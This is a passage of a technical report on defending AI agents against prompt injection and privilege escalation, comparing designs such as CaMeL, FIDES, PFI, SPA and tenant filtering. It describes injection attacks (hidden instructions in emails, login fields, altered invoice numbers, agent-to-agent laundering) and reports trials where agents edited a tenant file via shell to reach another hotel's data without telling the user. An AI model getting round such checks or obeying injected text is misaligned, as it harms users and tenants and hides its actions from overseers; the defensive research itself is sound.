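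Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that the score doesn't understate influence, but the proof holds only in the limit of very small changes to one fixed prompt, while an attacker can rewrite a whole email. Nearly every passage has some influence, so someone must also choose a threshold below which influence no longer counts, or use another model for that decision.

If a firm used such a threshold to remove Farah from the contributor set while her email was still in the context, Conflux's theorem would no longer apply, because it requires a record of everyone who influenced the action, however slightly. The firm would recover some useful work, but its protection would depend on how often the measurement was wrong, including when an attacker was trying to make it wrong.

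## Arrange the work so that needed permissions survive

The intersection rule counts only the people who have influenced an action by the time the agent takes it. A firm can therefore keep the permissions a task needs by controlling what reaches the model before each action. The agent can act before it reads a text, leave the reading to a separate agent, or follow a plan that the text cannot change. If none of these works, an authorised person can take responsibility for the text.

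### Act before reading

When an action doesn't depend on an outsider's text, the agent should take it before reading that text. Suppose Dana asks her agent to issue a refund she has already approved and to summarise the morning's emails from customers. The refund goes through if the agent issues it first, while Dana is the only contributor, but fails if the agent reads the emails first.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. A planner lists the documents to read and the actions to take, works out who would be a contributor at each point, and discards every order in which the rule would block an action. It then chooses the remaining plan with the lowest penalty, based on new contributors, sensitive documents, irreversible actions and separate contexts. The software still checks each action just before it runs, so a bad plan can waste work but cannot cause an escalation.

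Their example has two documents and two actions, and the same problem can arise at the support desk. Dana wants the agent to update the customer record from Eli's notes and to email a courier about the missing parcel mentioned in Farah's message. As before, Eli is allowed only to update the record, and Farah only to email the courier.

| Plan | Update the record | Email the courier |
|---|---|---|
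| Read both texts, then act | Refused because of Farah | Refused because of Eli |
| Read Eli's notes, update, read Farah's message, send | Allowed | Refused because of Eli |
| The same, with a fresh context for Farah's message | Allowed | Allowed |

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call a plan like the one in the middle row valid if neither action needs the other person's document. But under their rule, Eli remains a contributor after the update, so the email also needs a fresh context, which they discuss as a separate option. Dana's request can go into both contexts, but nothing that draws on Eli's notes can go into the second. If the agent rereads the updated record there, Eli becomes a contributor again.

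For some tasks, no order of steps preserves the needed permissions. Suppose the email to the courier must combine Farah's account of the missing parcel with Eli's findings. Eli may not send outside email, so neither reordering the steps nor starting a fresh context helps.

An agent that acts first also acts without knowing what the unread text contains. If one of the morning's emails reports that the bank has already reversed the charge, the customer will have received two refunds. This method suits actions the user has already decided on. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have tested their planner only on small formal models, not with a working language model.

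### Have a separate agent fill in a limited form

Most refunds do depend on what the customer wrote. The programmer who proposed the intersection rule in the August 2025 discussion also suggested a way to work within it, using a separate agent to read the outsider's text and ordinary code to check what it passes on. For a refund, the steps could be:

1. The software starts a reader, an agent with only Farah's permissions, and gives it her email. Even if the email takes over the reader, the reader can do only what Farah could do herself.
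2. The reader fills in a form with an order number and one of three reasons: charged twice, never arrived or damaged.
3. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to Farah and that the reason is one of the three. It discards everything else.
4. Dana's agent receives the form but not the email. It looks up the order and proposes a refund, taking the amount from the order record.

If Farah has four orders, there are 12 possible forms. Her email could have contained any instruction or story, but now she can only select one of the 12. The firm can test all of them in advance. Its code can also check the reason against the firm's records, such as the list of payments. Farah can still give a false reason for a real order, as she could on any refund page.

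The customer is still a contributor because she chose the order and the reason. The intersection rule would therefore still block the refund unless the firm lets customers trigger refunds through this form, perhaps up to £40. That permission is reasonable for a checked form but would be reckless for free text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt connect this problem to the older idea of a certified transformation, an approved procedure for handling data, but leave open when such a procedure would justify removing someone from the contributor set.

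#### Can the form still carry an attack?

One programmer in the same discussion objected that attackers would learn to escape from the reader, as they escape from virtual machines, so the main agent would still receive untrusted content. The proposer agreed that the content was untrusted and said this was why ordinary code had to check it. Designers should assume that attackers can submit the form directly.

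Another programmer argued that nobody can sanitise text for a language model, because all of it acts as instructions and the only way to learn what an input will do is to test that exact input. The proposer called this "wildly exaggerated" and said that an authenticated customer number and a few permitted fields might occasionally confuse a model, but would not realistically let an attacker control it unless the attacker had trained it. Someone else pointed out that an attack on a yes-or-no answer can only flip it, which does limited harm if the developer is prepared for either answer.

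The objection is convincing for free text but not for a short form. There are only 12 ways to fill in the form, so the firm can run most of the tests the objector wanted, or have ordinary code act on the form instead of the model. Adding a "comments" box would bring the problem back, because a prompt injection would fit in it.

#### Measuring how much an answer can carry

FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, ranks answers by how much information they can carry. A yes or no ranks lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy can let a yes or no from an untrusted source lead to an important action while rejecting free text from the same source.

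In one example, a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event. An isolated model with no tools reads the emails and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a fixed structure, which goes to the calendar without the planning model reading it. A dishonest sender can still make the agent create an unwanted meeting, but nothing else.

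The limit applies to each answer separately. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, so a developer should also limit the number of questions.

A form's main weakness is that it covers only the requests its designer expected. If a discount code fails and a customer pays too much, her request fits none of the three reasons, so a person has to handle it.

### Fix the plan before reading

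An agent can handle less predictable requests by planning the whole task before it reads any outside text. Willison proposed one way to do this in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores untrusted text and the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

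*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an employee a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the employee. An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this pattern into a program:

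1. The privileged model writes a short Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. A special interpreter runs it, calling the quarantined model whenever the program needs something from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks this record against the developer's policies.

In the GitHub case, a program written from the owner's request alone would have fetched and summarised the open issues. The outsider's issue could still have distorted the summary but could not have added the steps that leaked private data.

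#### The effect on the support desk

A fixed plan preserves permissions because the model that chooses the actions has read only the user's request. Suppose Dana asks her agent to refund order 1182 and then answer the question in Farah's latest email. Dana chose both actions, as well as which order to refund and whom to answer. Only the quarantined model, which drafts the answer, reads Farah's email, so Farah can't influence the refund and the agent is still allowed to issue it.

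The email to the courier is a harder case because no reading order would preserve the permission to send it. With a fixed plan, Eli's notes supply only some of the email's wording. The procedure in Conflux would not count Eli, because the planning model has not read his notes and they don't decide what the email affects. But Conflux's definition of escalation would count him. The firm must decide whether someone who supplies words for an email needs permission to send it. Dana would also have to release Eli's notes, because the courier isn't allowed to read them.

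#### Results from 2025

Early reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion on the same benchmark by up to 30%.

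FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading it would restrict the agent further, so the planning model can still read trusted material. The model can open a hidden variable, but it loses permissions as if it had read the text normally. In 2025 tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With hidden variables but no policies, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and obeying instructions in it. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model.

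The FIDES paper also sorts AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must examine the data before it can choose its next step. It must in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, many of which involve following instructions in a file. About 20 of the 97 tasks therefore cannot be completed with a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

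Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) handles such tasks by asking the user. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the work between a trusted agent and an untrusted one, each with its own access token. The untrusted agent's token can cover harmless tools such as web search, so it can do more than a quarantined model. It returns its results as identifiers, such as #DATA0, which the trusted agent can pass on without reading. If the trusted agent tries to use an identifier in a sensitive action, or needs to follow the text it stands for, PFI alerts the user.

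In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks with an ordinary agent and on none with PFI. PFI raised 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked about every tool call. It took 63% longer than an ordinary agent. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, because the user could then refuse. A user who approves nearly everything would let some of these attacks through.

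### What outside text can still change

Even when an outsider cannot change the agent's plan, their text can supply values for it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who has an agent fetch an invoice from Acme on Monday, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. The agent correctly plans to look up the account number on the invoice and send the payment there. If an attacker has altered the number, the agent pays the attacker. The attack needs no hidden instruction, so a filter for prompt injection would find nothing.

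Outside text can also determine which planned steps an agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Suppose Dana's agent plans to issue a refund if Farah's email reports a double charge, and to send a reply otherwise. Farah cannot add a third action, but her email determines which of the two the agent takes.

| What the text supplies | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
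| Content | A summary of the email | The summary is empty or false |
| An argument | The account to pay | The money goes to the wrong account |
| A choice of branch | Whether the email reports a double charge | A false claim leads to a refund |

A fixed plan therefore cannot replace the intersection rule. The software must still count whoever wrote the invoice as a contributor to the payment, and Farah as a contributor to any refund that depends on her email. It can avoid this by taking the sensitive value from a source the outsider doesn't control, such as the firm's own list of supplier accounts.

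### Keep the plan safe across requests and agents

CaMeL and FIDES plan one task for one agent. Newer systems deal with agents that keep information for later requests or pass work to one another.

#### Later requests

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, calls its planning model once per request, before any tool runs. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, and ordinary software checks the whole plan before it runs. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request without asking the model for another, so that repeated attempts cannot lead the planner towards a plan that wrongly passes the check.

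SPA stores Monday's invoice with a label that records how far it can be trusted. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the invoice, and the contents return with their original label when the plan runs. SPA also labels every step that depends on a condition, so a refund that depends on Farah's email counts as untrusted even if Dana supplied the order number.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version they divided into several requests.

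| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | Attack success without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks reduced the useful work completed by nearly half and prevented very few attacks in these tests, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all of them. The benchmark also counted two successful attacks in runs where SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang accept that their attacks are a weak test of text that stays in memory until a later request. Most of the lost tasks needed an untrusted value in a sensitive action, as the Acme payment does, and SPA refuses that payment even if the invoice is genuine. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of these tasks with separate requirements for each argument, or with limited endorsement after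 an explicit check.

#### Several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can be vulnerable even when each one runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asks a main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent returns the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent doesn't change its plan, but it pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so it sends both the Slack message and the email.

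A handover between agents can launder data just as copying a file can, by losing the record of where the data came from. To prevent this, Multi-CaMeL gives each handover two channels. One carries the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. The interpreter keeps the channels separate and preserves the record of where the data came from.

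Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with Multi-CaMeL. Older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

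On 112 tasks that needed several agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the test, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance. Neither system had policies on the arguments of tool calls in these tests, so neither would have stopped a payment to an altered account.

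### Let a restricted agent react to what it reads

Some tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a sub-agent reads the outside text and can still use tools, but its privileges drop to match the source of the text. The main agent receives the result sealed, so it keeps its own privileges. It can pass the result to a tool that accepts sealed data, but if it opens the result, its privileges drop too.

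The ELBA system has agents write programs in Haskell, a programming language in which a program's type describes what kind of value it produces and which outside effects it can have. A checker rejects any program of the wrong type before it runs. For example, a developer can create a type for bibliography entries that only the database lookup can produce, and let the agent write nothing else to the bibliography file. In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent. A firm could similarly make its refund tool accept only order numbers that its own order system has returned. Types cannot enforce every rule before the program runs, so a separate library tracks the sources of data during the run.

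For the support desk, a sub-agent with Farah's permissions could read her email, look at her ticket and decide which further details it needs. It could then return a sealed draft for Dana's agent to send, but it still could not issue a refund.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, with no attacker present.

| Model | CaMeL with policies | ELBA with policies | CaMeL without | ELBA without |
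|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

With policies switched on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but the policies caused many tasks to fail in both systems. ELBA also took about three times as long, because its agents call the model again as they learn more.

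These models resisted every attack in the standard test even without policies, so that test could not show whether the policies helped. The researchers therefore replaced each affected sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text to simulate a completely successful injection. Without policies, the models resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks. With policies, every model resisted all 735 but completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks, down from 67% to 76%. This is better evidence than a low attack rate on a benchmark because it shows what happens when the model does fail, though the protection still depends on the policies being right.

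### Endorse the text

If an outsider's text has to direct a sensitive action, an authorised person can endorse it. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat content from a less trusted source as one's own. The endorser then takes the author's place in the contributor set, so the choice of endorser matters. Dana's agent has these permissions after reading Farah's email:

| Who endorsed the email | Contributors who count | Actions the agent may take |
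|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Dana and Farah | View the ticket, send an outside email |
| Eli | Dana and Eli | View the ticket, update the record |
| Dana | Dana | All four |

Eli can take responsibility for the email, but he cannot authorise a refund by doing so. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that, in general, endorsement can change the recorded authors but cannot give anyone a new permission. The firm should still keep Farah's name in its history of the text, in case Eli was wrong to endorse it.

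When Dana endorses a text, she accepts it regardless of what action follows from it. The one-time grant she could give Farah permits a particular refund regardless of what Farah writes, so it is safer when Dana knows which action she wants. Endorsement is more convenient when the text contains a list of things to do.

#### One question instead of ten

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted source. If the agent reads the email normally, the user has to approve ten actions, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

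Their system, PRUDENTIA, adds this choice to FIDES. It also tells the planning model which policies apply and requires the model to explain why it needs to open a hidden variable. The model can then avoid opening text it only has to pass on. If it has to open a variable, it can ask for endorsement or accept the loss of permissions. Accepting the loss is better when no sensitive action remains.

In tests on AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions across its completed tasks and FIDES needed 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On a browser benchmark where the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions and no attack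 succeeded, whereas attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time.

The intervention counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every legitimate request. For runs with attacks, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user notices and stops an injected action. Because one endorsement replaces ten decisions, a single mistake can affect all ten tasks. If the email also hides an eleventh task in tiny white text, the endorsement covers that task too. The firm should keep enforcing the task limit so that endorsed text still cannot lead to actions unrelated to the user's request.

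#### What the endorser must see

Dana can take responsibility only for what she has seen. The software should show her:

- the complete text as the model will receive it, including anything that the original formatting hides
- who wrote it and how it arrived, taken from the firm's records
- which sensitive actions it could lead to

PFI's alerts show the untrusted text, its source and how the agent wants to use it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of their prompt to future work, but recommend including security labels and sources, because an attacker cannot change the labels. A short extract is easier to check than a long email. Dana could compare a form containing "order 1182, charged twice" with the payment record and then endorse it, without making the rest of the email trusted.

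An endorsement should apply to one exact version of a text, as with a vendor's instructions. PFI also offers a "Trust Always" option that automatically trusts later data with the same source details. This saves time, but it accepts text that nobody has read yet, so a firm should use it only for sources where every author has the necessary permissions.

Endorsing an email does not lift the limits on sharing confidential data. If Dana endorses one, the recipient check still applies to anything the agent sends. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar option for lifting those limits, because whether someone should share confidential data depends on the situation.

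#### Why the agent may not endorse

The agent is not allowed to endorse text or issue grants, because Farah's email could have persuaded it to do so. A separate model that reads the email has the same weakness.

The agent may ask for an endorsement, preferably before its planning model has read the text. In PRUDENTIA, the model can ask for endorsement or leave the text untrusted, but software outside the model keeps the labels and blocks any action that breaks a policy. The endorsement must come from Dana through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

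Ordinary code can apply an endorsement that the firm has made in advance. In the refund form check, for example, someone with authority over refunds decides which values the form may contain and which actions each value allows. The code then applies those rules without reading the customer's story.

### Choose a method by task

| Task | Method | Main cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user has already decided on the action | Act before reading | The unread text might have changed the decision |
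| Two actions need texts by different people | Use a separate context for each | Neither context may use results from the other |
| The action needs a few facts from an outsider | Have a separate agent fill in a limited form | The outsider can lie within the form, and unusual cases need a person |
| The agent only has to summarise or forward the text | Fix the plan and hide the text from the planning model | The content can still be false |
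| A later request uses stored text | Store it with its label, as SPA does | The agent refuses many legitimate actions |
| One agent passes work to another | Separate instructions from data, as Multi-CaMeL does | Outside text can still choose arguments and branches |
| The agent must read before choosing harmless steps | Use a sub-agent with the source's permissions | It runs more slowly, and strict policies block many tasks |
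| The text must direct sensitive actions | Have someone with those permissions endorse it | One careless endorsement can allow several harmful actions |
| One sensitive action combines texts by people who lack permission for it | Obtain endorsements or grants, or have a person act | The agent cannot finish the task alone |

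## Where the rule breaks down: agents serving several tenants

Everyone at the support desk deals with the same firm, but many agents run on a service that several organisations share. Each organisation is a tenant, and a multi-tenant service runs the same software for all of them while keeping their data apart. If Dana's firm and a hotel chain rent the same ticket system from a provider, both are tenants. Farah isn't a tenant, because she is a customer of Dana's firm, and her right to view her ticket exists only within that firm's part of the system.

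Under the intersection rule, an agent is useful only if the contributors have some permissions in common. Colleagues usually do, but two tenants normally have none, because the provider has promised each of them that no other customer can access its data.

### Two tenants leave the agent with nothing

Suppose Grace is the hotel chain's administrator, and Hugo, a support engineer at the provider, is allowed to work on any tenant's records. Hugo asks an agent to handle one message from Dana and one from Grace.

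| Action | Hugo | Dana | Grace | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View the firm's records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Update the firm's records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| View the hotel chain's records | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Update the hotel chain's records | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Once the agent has read both messages, it may do nothing for either tenant. The sets of targets that Dana and Grace may act on have no member in common, whatever the action a:

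T(Dana, a) ∩ T(Grace, a) = ∅

A firm can often fix internal label creep, for example by keeping a better record of who wrote a page. Here the record is already exact and the permissions are correct. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved that no safe rule using the same information permits more, so any rule that let the agent update the firm's records would also let Grace influence them. The provider has to change either what the agent reads or what the tenants have agreed to.

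If an agent keeps one context for all its tenants, a single short message from any of them, such as Grace, can lock it out of everyone else's work. The recipient check is almost as strict, since only the provider's own staff may read a reply that draws on two tenants' messages.

### A missing tenant name allows too much

The opposite error occurs when the access-control system stores actions without the tenant they apply to. Providers commonly give every tenant the same set of roles, so Dana and Grace may both hold a role called "administrator" that includes "update records".

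| Action as recorded | Dana | Grace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update records | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Update the firm's records | Yes | No | Refused |
| Update the hotel chain's records | No | Yes | Refused |

If the software compares only the names in the first row, Grace's message can lead Hugo's agent to change Dana's customer records. This is the "delete own files" error again, and the same check on arguments prevents it if the tenant is part of the target. The consequences are worse here because Hugo's account is allowed to update every tenant's records, so nothing else stops the agent if the check is faulty. Users soon complain about an agent that can do nothing, but they can easily miss this error because an agent that can do too much seems to work well.

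Tenant names can also collide. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes hotel-management software in which each hotel is a numbered tenant and a user's group names contain the numbers of that user's hotels. During development, the software accepted digits from any script, so two groups could refer to the same hotel even though their numbers looked different to an administrator because one used Arabic-Indic digits. The software now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

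### Jobs that have to cross tenants

A provider could avoid both errors by never letting one agent read more than one tenant's text. Some jobs seem to require mixing tenants' text, though most of them need less of it than they first appear to.

The rule works when Hugo is helping a single customer. He starts one run for Dana's firm, where the agent may do only what he and Dana are both allowed to do, and a separate run for the hotel chain. The rule is harder to apply when he suspects that both have the same fault. He can have one agent per tenant fill in a short form with the software version, the error code and the time, and let ordinary code compare the forms. If both tenants need a repair, he starts each repair from his own instructions. This takes some redesign, but fault reports have few fields, so it shouldn't lose much.

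Security monitoring is harder because attackers write some of the evidence. An attacker can type an instruction to the agent into the username field of a login page, and the failed attempt goes into the log. An agent that reads every tenant's logs and can suspend accounts is therefore exposed to anyone who can reach any tenant's login page. Under the intersection rule, it couldn't suspend any accounts. Instead, a separate detector for each tenant can report only a network address and a count, and ordinary code can add up how many tenants report the same address. The provider also needs a grant, because one tenant's report would now cause a block at another. Each tenant could agree in its contract that the provider may block an address on its service for an hour once five tenants have reported it. An attacker with accounts at five tenants could still get an innocent address blocked, so the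 block should be short and easy to reverse.

A manager of many hotels is entitled to access every tenant involved, but the guests and staff whose text her agent reads are not. If she wants to compare last month's occupancy, ordinary code can calculate one total per hotel and give the model only those numbers. To answer complaints at all her hotels, the agent can use a separate run for each. Moving a guest from a full hotel to another, however, requires using one tenant's information to change another's data. She can permit that with a one-time grant for one booking on fixed dates.

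The rule works unchanged for joint projects. Suppose Dana's firm and the hotel chain are connecting their booking systems, and the firm gives Grace a guest account that can edit one shared folder. An agent that has read text by both women may edit that folder and nothing else, which is what both organisations want. The software must link the guest account to Grace's usual account, or a note she writes from her usual account will block work on the folder. Once the project ends and the firm closes the guest account, her old notes will also block work on the folder unless someone at the firm endorses them.

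### Why checking the tenant number isn't enough

In most of these jobs, each run should stay within one tenant. Developers usually enforce this with a tool argument. For example, a tool for listing bookings takes a hotel number, and the server checks that the user may access that hotel before it returns anything.

*CVE-2026-12686* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an application that did not adequately check the company number in a request. A logged-in user could change the number and reach another company's billing data. A proper check would fix this flaw, but Baig and colleagues study a problem that remains even when the check is correct.

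In an ordinary program, the developer's code determines the hotel number. In an agent, the model fills it in after reading text that outsiders may have written. If the user may access three hotels, the server accepts any of the three, including one that an attacker chose. Let E(p) be the set of tenants that user p may access. Then:

Reachable(p) = all the records of every tenant in E(p)

One successful injection can therefore reach the user's whole list, even if he was working on a single hotel. Baig and colleagues call the model a stochastic deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, it holds more authority than the task needs. But it may also act differently on identical input, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can't certify it, because a run of successes only puts an upper limit on how often it fails.

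Their design takes the choice away from the model. It has five requirements, which they call invariants:

1. No tool has an argument that selects a tenant. The agent asks for bookings, not for the bookings of hotel 12.
2. The list of permitted tenants comes only from a signed token, a credential that the agent can't alter without breaking the signature.
3. Software below the tools adds the tenant filter to every database query, so that the developer of a new tool can't forget it.
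4. The filter covers every table that a query combines, not just the main one. The hotels share a guest registry, and in the worst case 15.72% of one table's rows pointed to a record belonging to another hotel. Without this requirement, a correctly filtered list of bookings could still reveal other hotels' guests.
5. One function masks personal data, such as phone numbers, in everything the tools return. Guests' names stay visible because reception staff need them.

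Baig and colleagues argue that these requirements confine an agent to its user's tenants even if an attacker controls the model completely. The argument is not a machine-checked proof, and it assumes that no data leaves by another route and that administrators have assigned the right hotels to each user.

### The 373 trials

To test the first requirement, Baig and colleagues gave agents hotel tasks and access to a tool server, which alone held the database password. The user was entitled to data from three hotels but was working in one. A trial counted as a leak if the server returned data from another hotel. The 373 trials covered eight model configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In 130 of them, the user's message asked for a second hotel's figures for a plausible business comparison.

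| Version of the tool | Trials | Tried to read the other hotel | Succeeded through the tool | Succeeded another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model supplies the hotel number | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| The same, with an instruction never to read other hotels | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No hotel number in the tool | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |

The server was bound to serve all 26 attempts, because it accepts any hotel on the user's list. Whether these were leaks is also debatable, since the request was in the user's own message and he had a right to the data. Baig and colleagues chose an ordinary request to show that no detector can tell a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one by its wording. The trials are more informative about the models, since the three versions of GPT-5.6 declined all 15 requests, while every other model tried to read the second hotel's data each time.

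The models also differed in how they handled cruder attacks. With the hotel number in the tool, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each followed a fake system directive in all 18 trials. Gemini also followed an instruction hidden in a guest's note in nine of 18 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini in none. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 followed neither kind of instruction in any trial. Switching models could therefore change a provider's leak rate even if its own code stays the same.

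The explicit instruction prevented every leak in 33 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Removing the hotel number gives a different kind of assurance, because the model then cannot name another hotel in any call.

Twelve agents used a shell to get around this, since the test software kept the permitted hotel in an ordinary file that they could edit. Seven changed the hotel in that file, five wrote a new file, and none told the user. Gemini got around it in 11 of its 13 trials with the plausible request and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13. Claude never did, although it had a shell in many of its trials. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar files, so it found only the five agents that had written one. Some agents also picked up the session file of a different trial, so the log recorded their reads under that trial.

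The hotel company's own system uses signed tokens instead of an editable file. It rejected all seven kinds of request the researchers sent with a missing, altered or otherwise invalid token. They did not create a valid token to check that the system would accept it. Removing the tenant argument is therefore useful only if the agent can't edit the list that replaces it.

### Long tenant lists can slow the database

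Taking the tenants from a token can slow queries for users with several hotels. When a query is for a single hotel, the database uses an index, a sorted list of hotel numbers, to go straight to the right rows. With several hotels, the query has to test each row against a list. The obvious way to do this, applying a function to every row's hotel number, makes the database go through the whole index.

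On the largest indexed table, this took a median of 5,781 milliseconds for a user with three hotels. Baig and colleagues fixed it by having the query turn the user's list into a small temporary table and match it against the bookings, so the database could look up each hotel in the index. This returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, 57 times as fast. The fix needs an index on the tenant number, which about a fifth of the tables lacked.

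The company can't yet use the repair in production because it belongs to a version of the design that puts the filter inside the database, and changing the production database needs approval. The current version filters in application code. It took 453 milliseconds with three hotels but about ten seconds with 15, because the database switched to a worse search plan. The database version took about 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels. It is also safer because it refuses the query if a developer bypasses the application's filter. In the current version, bypassing that filter lets the program read every tenant's data. Much of the extra time came from another missing index, so keeping tenants apart doesn't have to add that much time.

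### What remains open for a user with many tenants

The guarantee only stops an agent from reading outside its user's list, so it does little for someone whose list is long. If a manager is entitled to 40 hotels, an instruction in a guest's note at one of them could lead her agent to read the other 39. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When a tool has to work on one particular hotel, their design lets the agent pick it from the user's list, so the model is again making the choice. A provider could instead have the manager choose the hotel on a screen that the agent can't operate, then issue a token for that hotel alone.

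The intersection rule covers another part of the gap. Suppose the agent reads a guest's note at one hotel and proposes to change the room prices at another. The token limits the agent to what its user may reach, and it allows this change because the manager may change prices at both hotels. The rule also uses the contributor set to limit the agent to what the author of the text may cause. It blocks the change because the guest may not change prices at either hotel.

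### Filter document search by tenant

Agents also get data through document searches, which rank results by relevance. If tenants share one index, the best match for a question may belong to another tenant. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a remedy in open-source software they work on at Red Hat. The software labels each document with its tenant when the document enters the system. It then applies the recipient check before anything reaches the model, so a search returns only documents that the user's tenant may read.

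One test used three tenants with 100 documents each and 300 queries from one tenant about another's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one document that the user had no right to read. With it, none did. The filter also blocked all 90 prompts written to make the system reveal other tenants' data. Without it, between 62% and 80% of those prompts succeeded, because the search returned relevant documents regardless of who could read them.

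The check added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the model took several seconds to answer. However, the filter has to apply during the search. Some databases can only remove other tenants' documents afterwards, when those documents may already fill nearly all the results. In a test of this method, nothing leaked, but the share of relevant passages among the top five results fell from 100% with 100 passages to 0.2% with 50,000.

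The zero leakage is expected if the labels and the users' identities are correct, which Arceo and Narsing assume. They also found no leaks when the user's application applied the filter, but an attacker who controls that application can skip the filter. Running the agent on the server prevents this, but it added about three seconds to each answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

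The filter keeps other tenants' documents out of the context, but it doesn't protect a tenant from malicious text in its own documents. Farah's email belongs to Dana's tenant, so the search will return it and its text can still steer Dana's agent. The filter also can't remove text that is already in a conversation. If Hugo switches from one tenant to the other without starting a new conversation, the first tenant's documents stay in the agent's context.

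### Separate models and deleted contexts

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates tenants further. The tenants are the human resources, finance and research departments of one organisation. Each department has its own running copy of the model and its own document database. When a session ends, the software deletes the conversation, the uploaded files and the temporary data derived from them.

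No prompt from one department obtained another's documents, because the model that received the prompt had no access to them. The remaining risks were in the surrounding systems. Two of 35 attempts to guess or steal database passwords succeeded, and two of 20 log entries exposed another tenant's data. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as a 92% success rate.

Deletion was less reliable. The researchers interrupted it in various ways over 72 tests:

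| What could go wrong | Tests in which the protection held |
|---|---|
| The program crashes before it deletes local files | 90% |
| The network or server fails before remote deletion | 87% |
| Another program captures the screen | 50% |
| The deletion timer fails | 80% |

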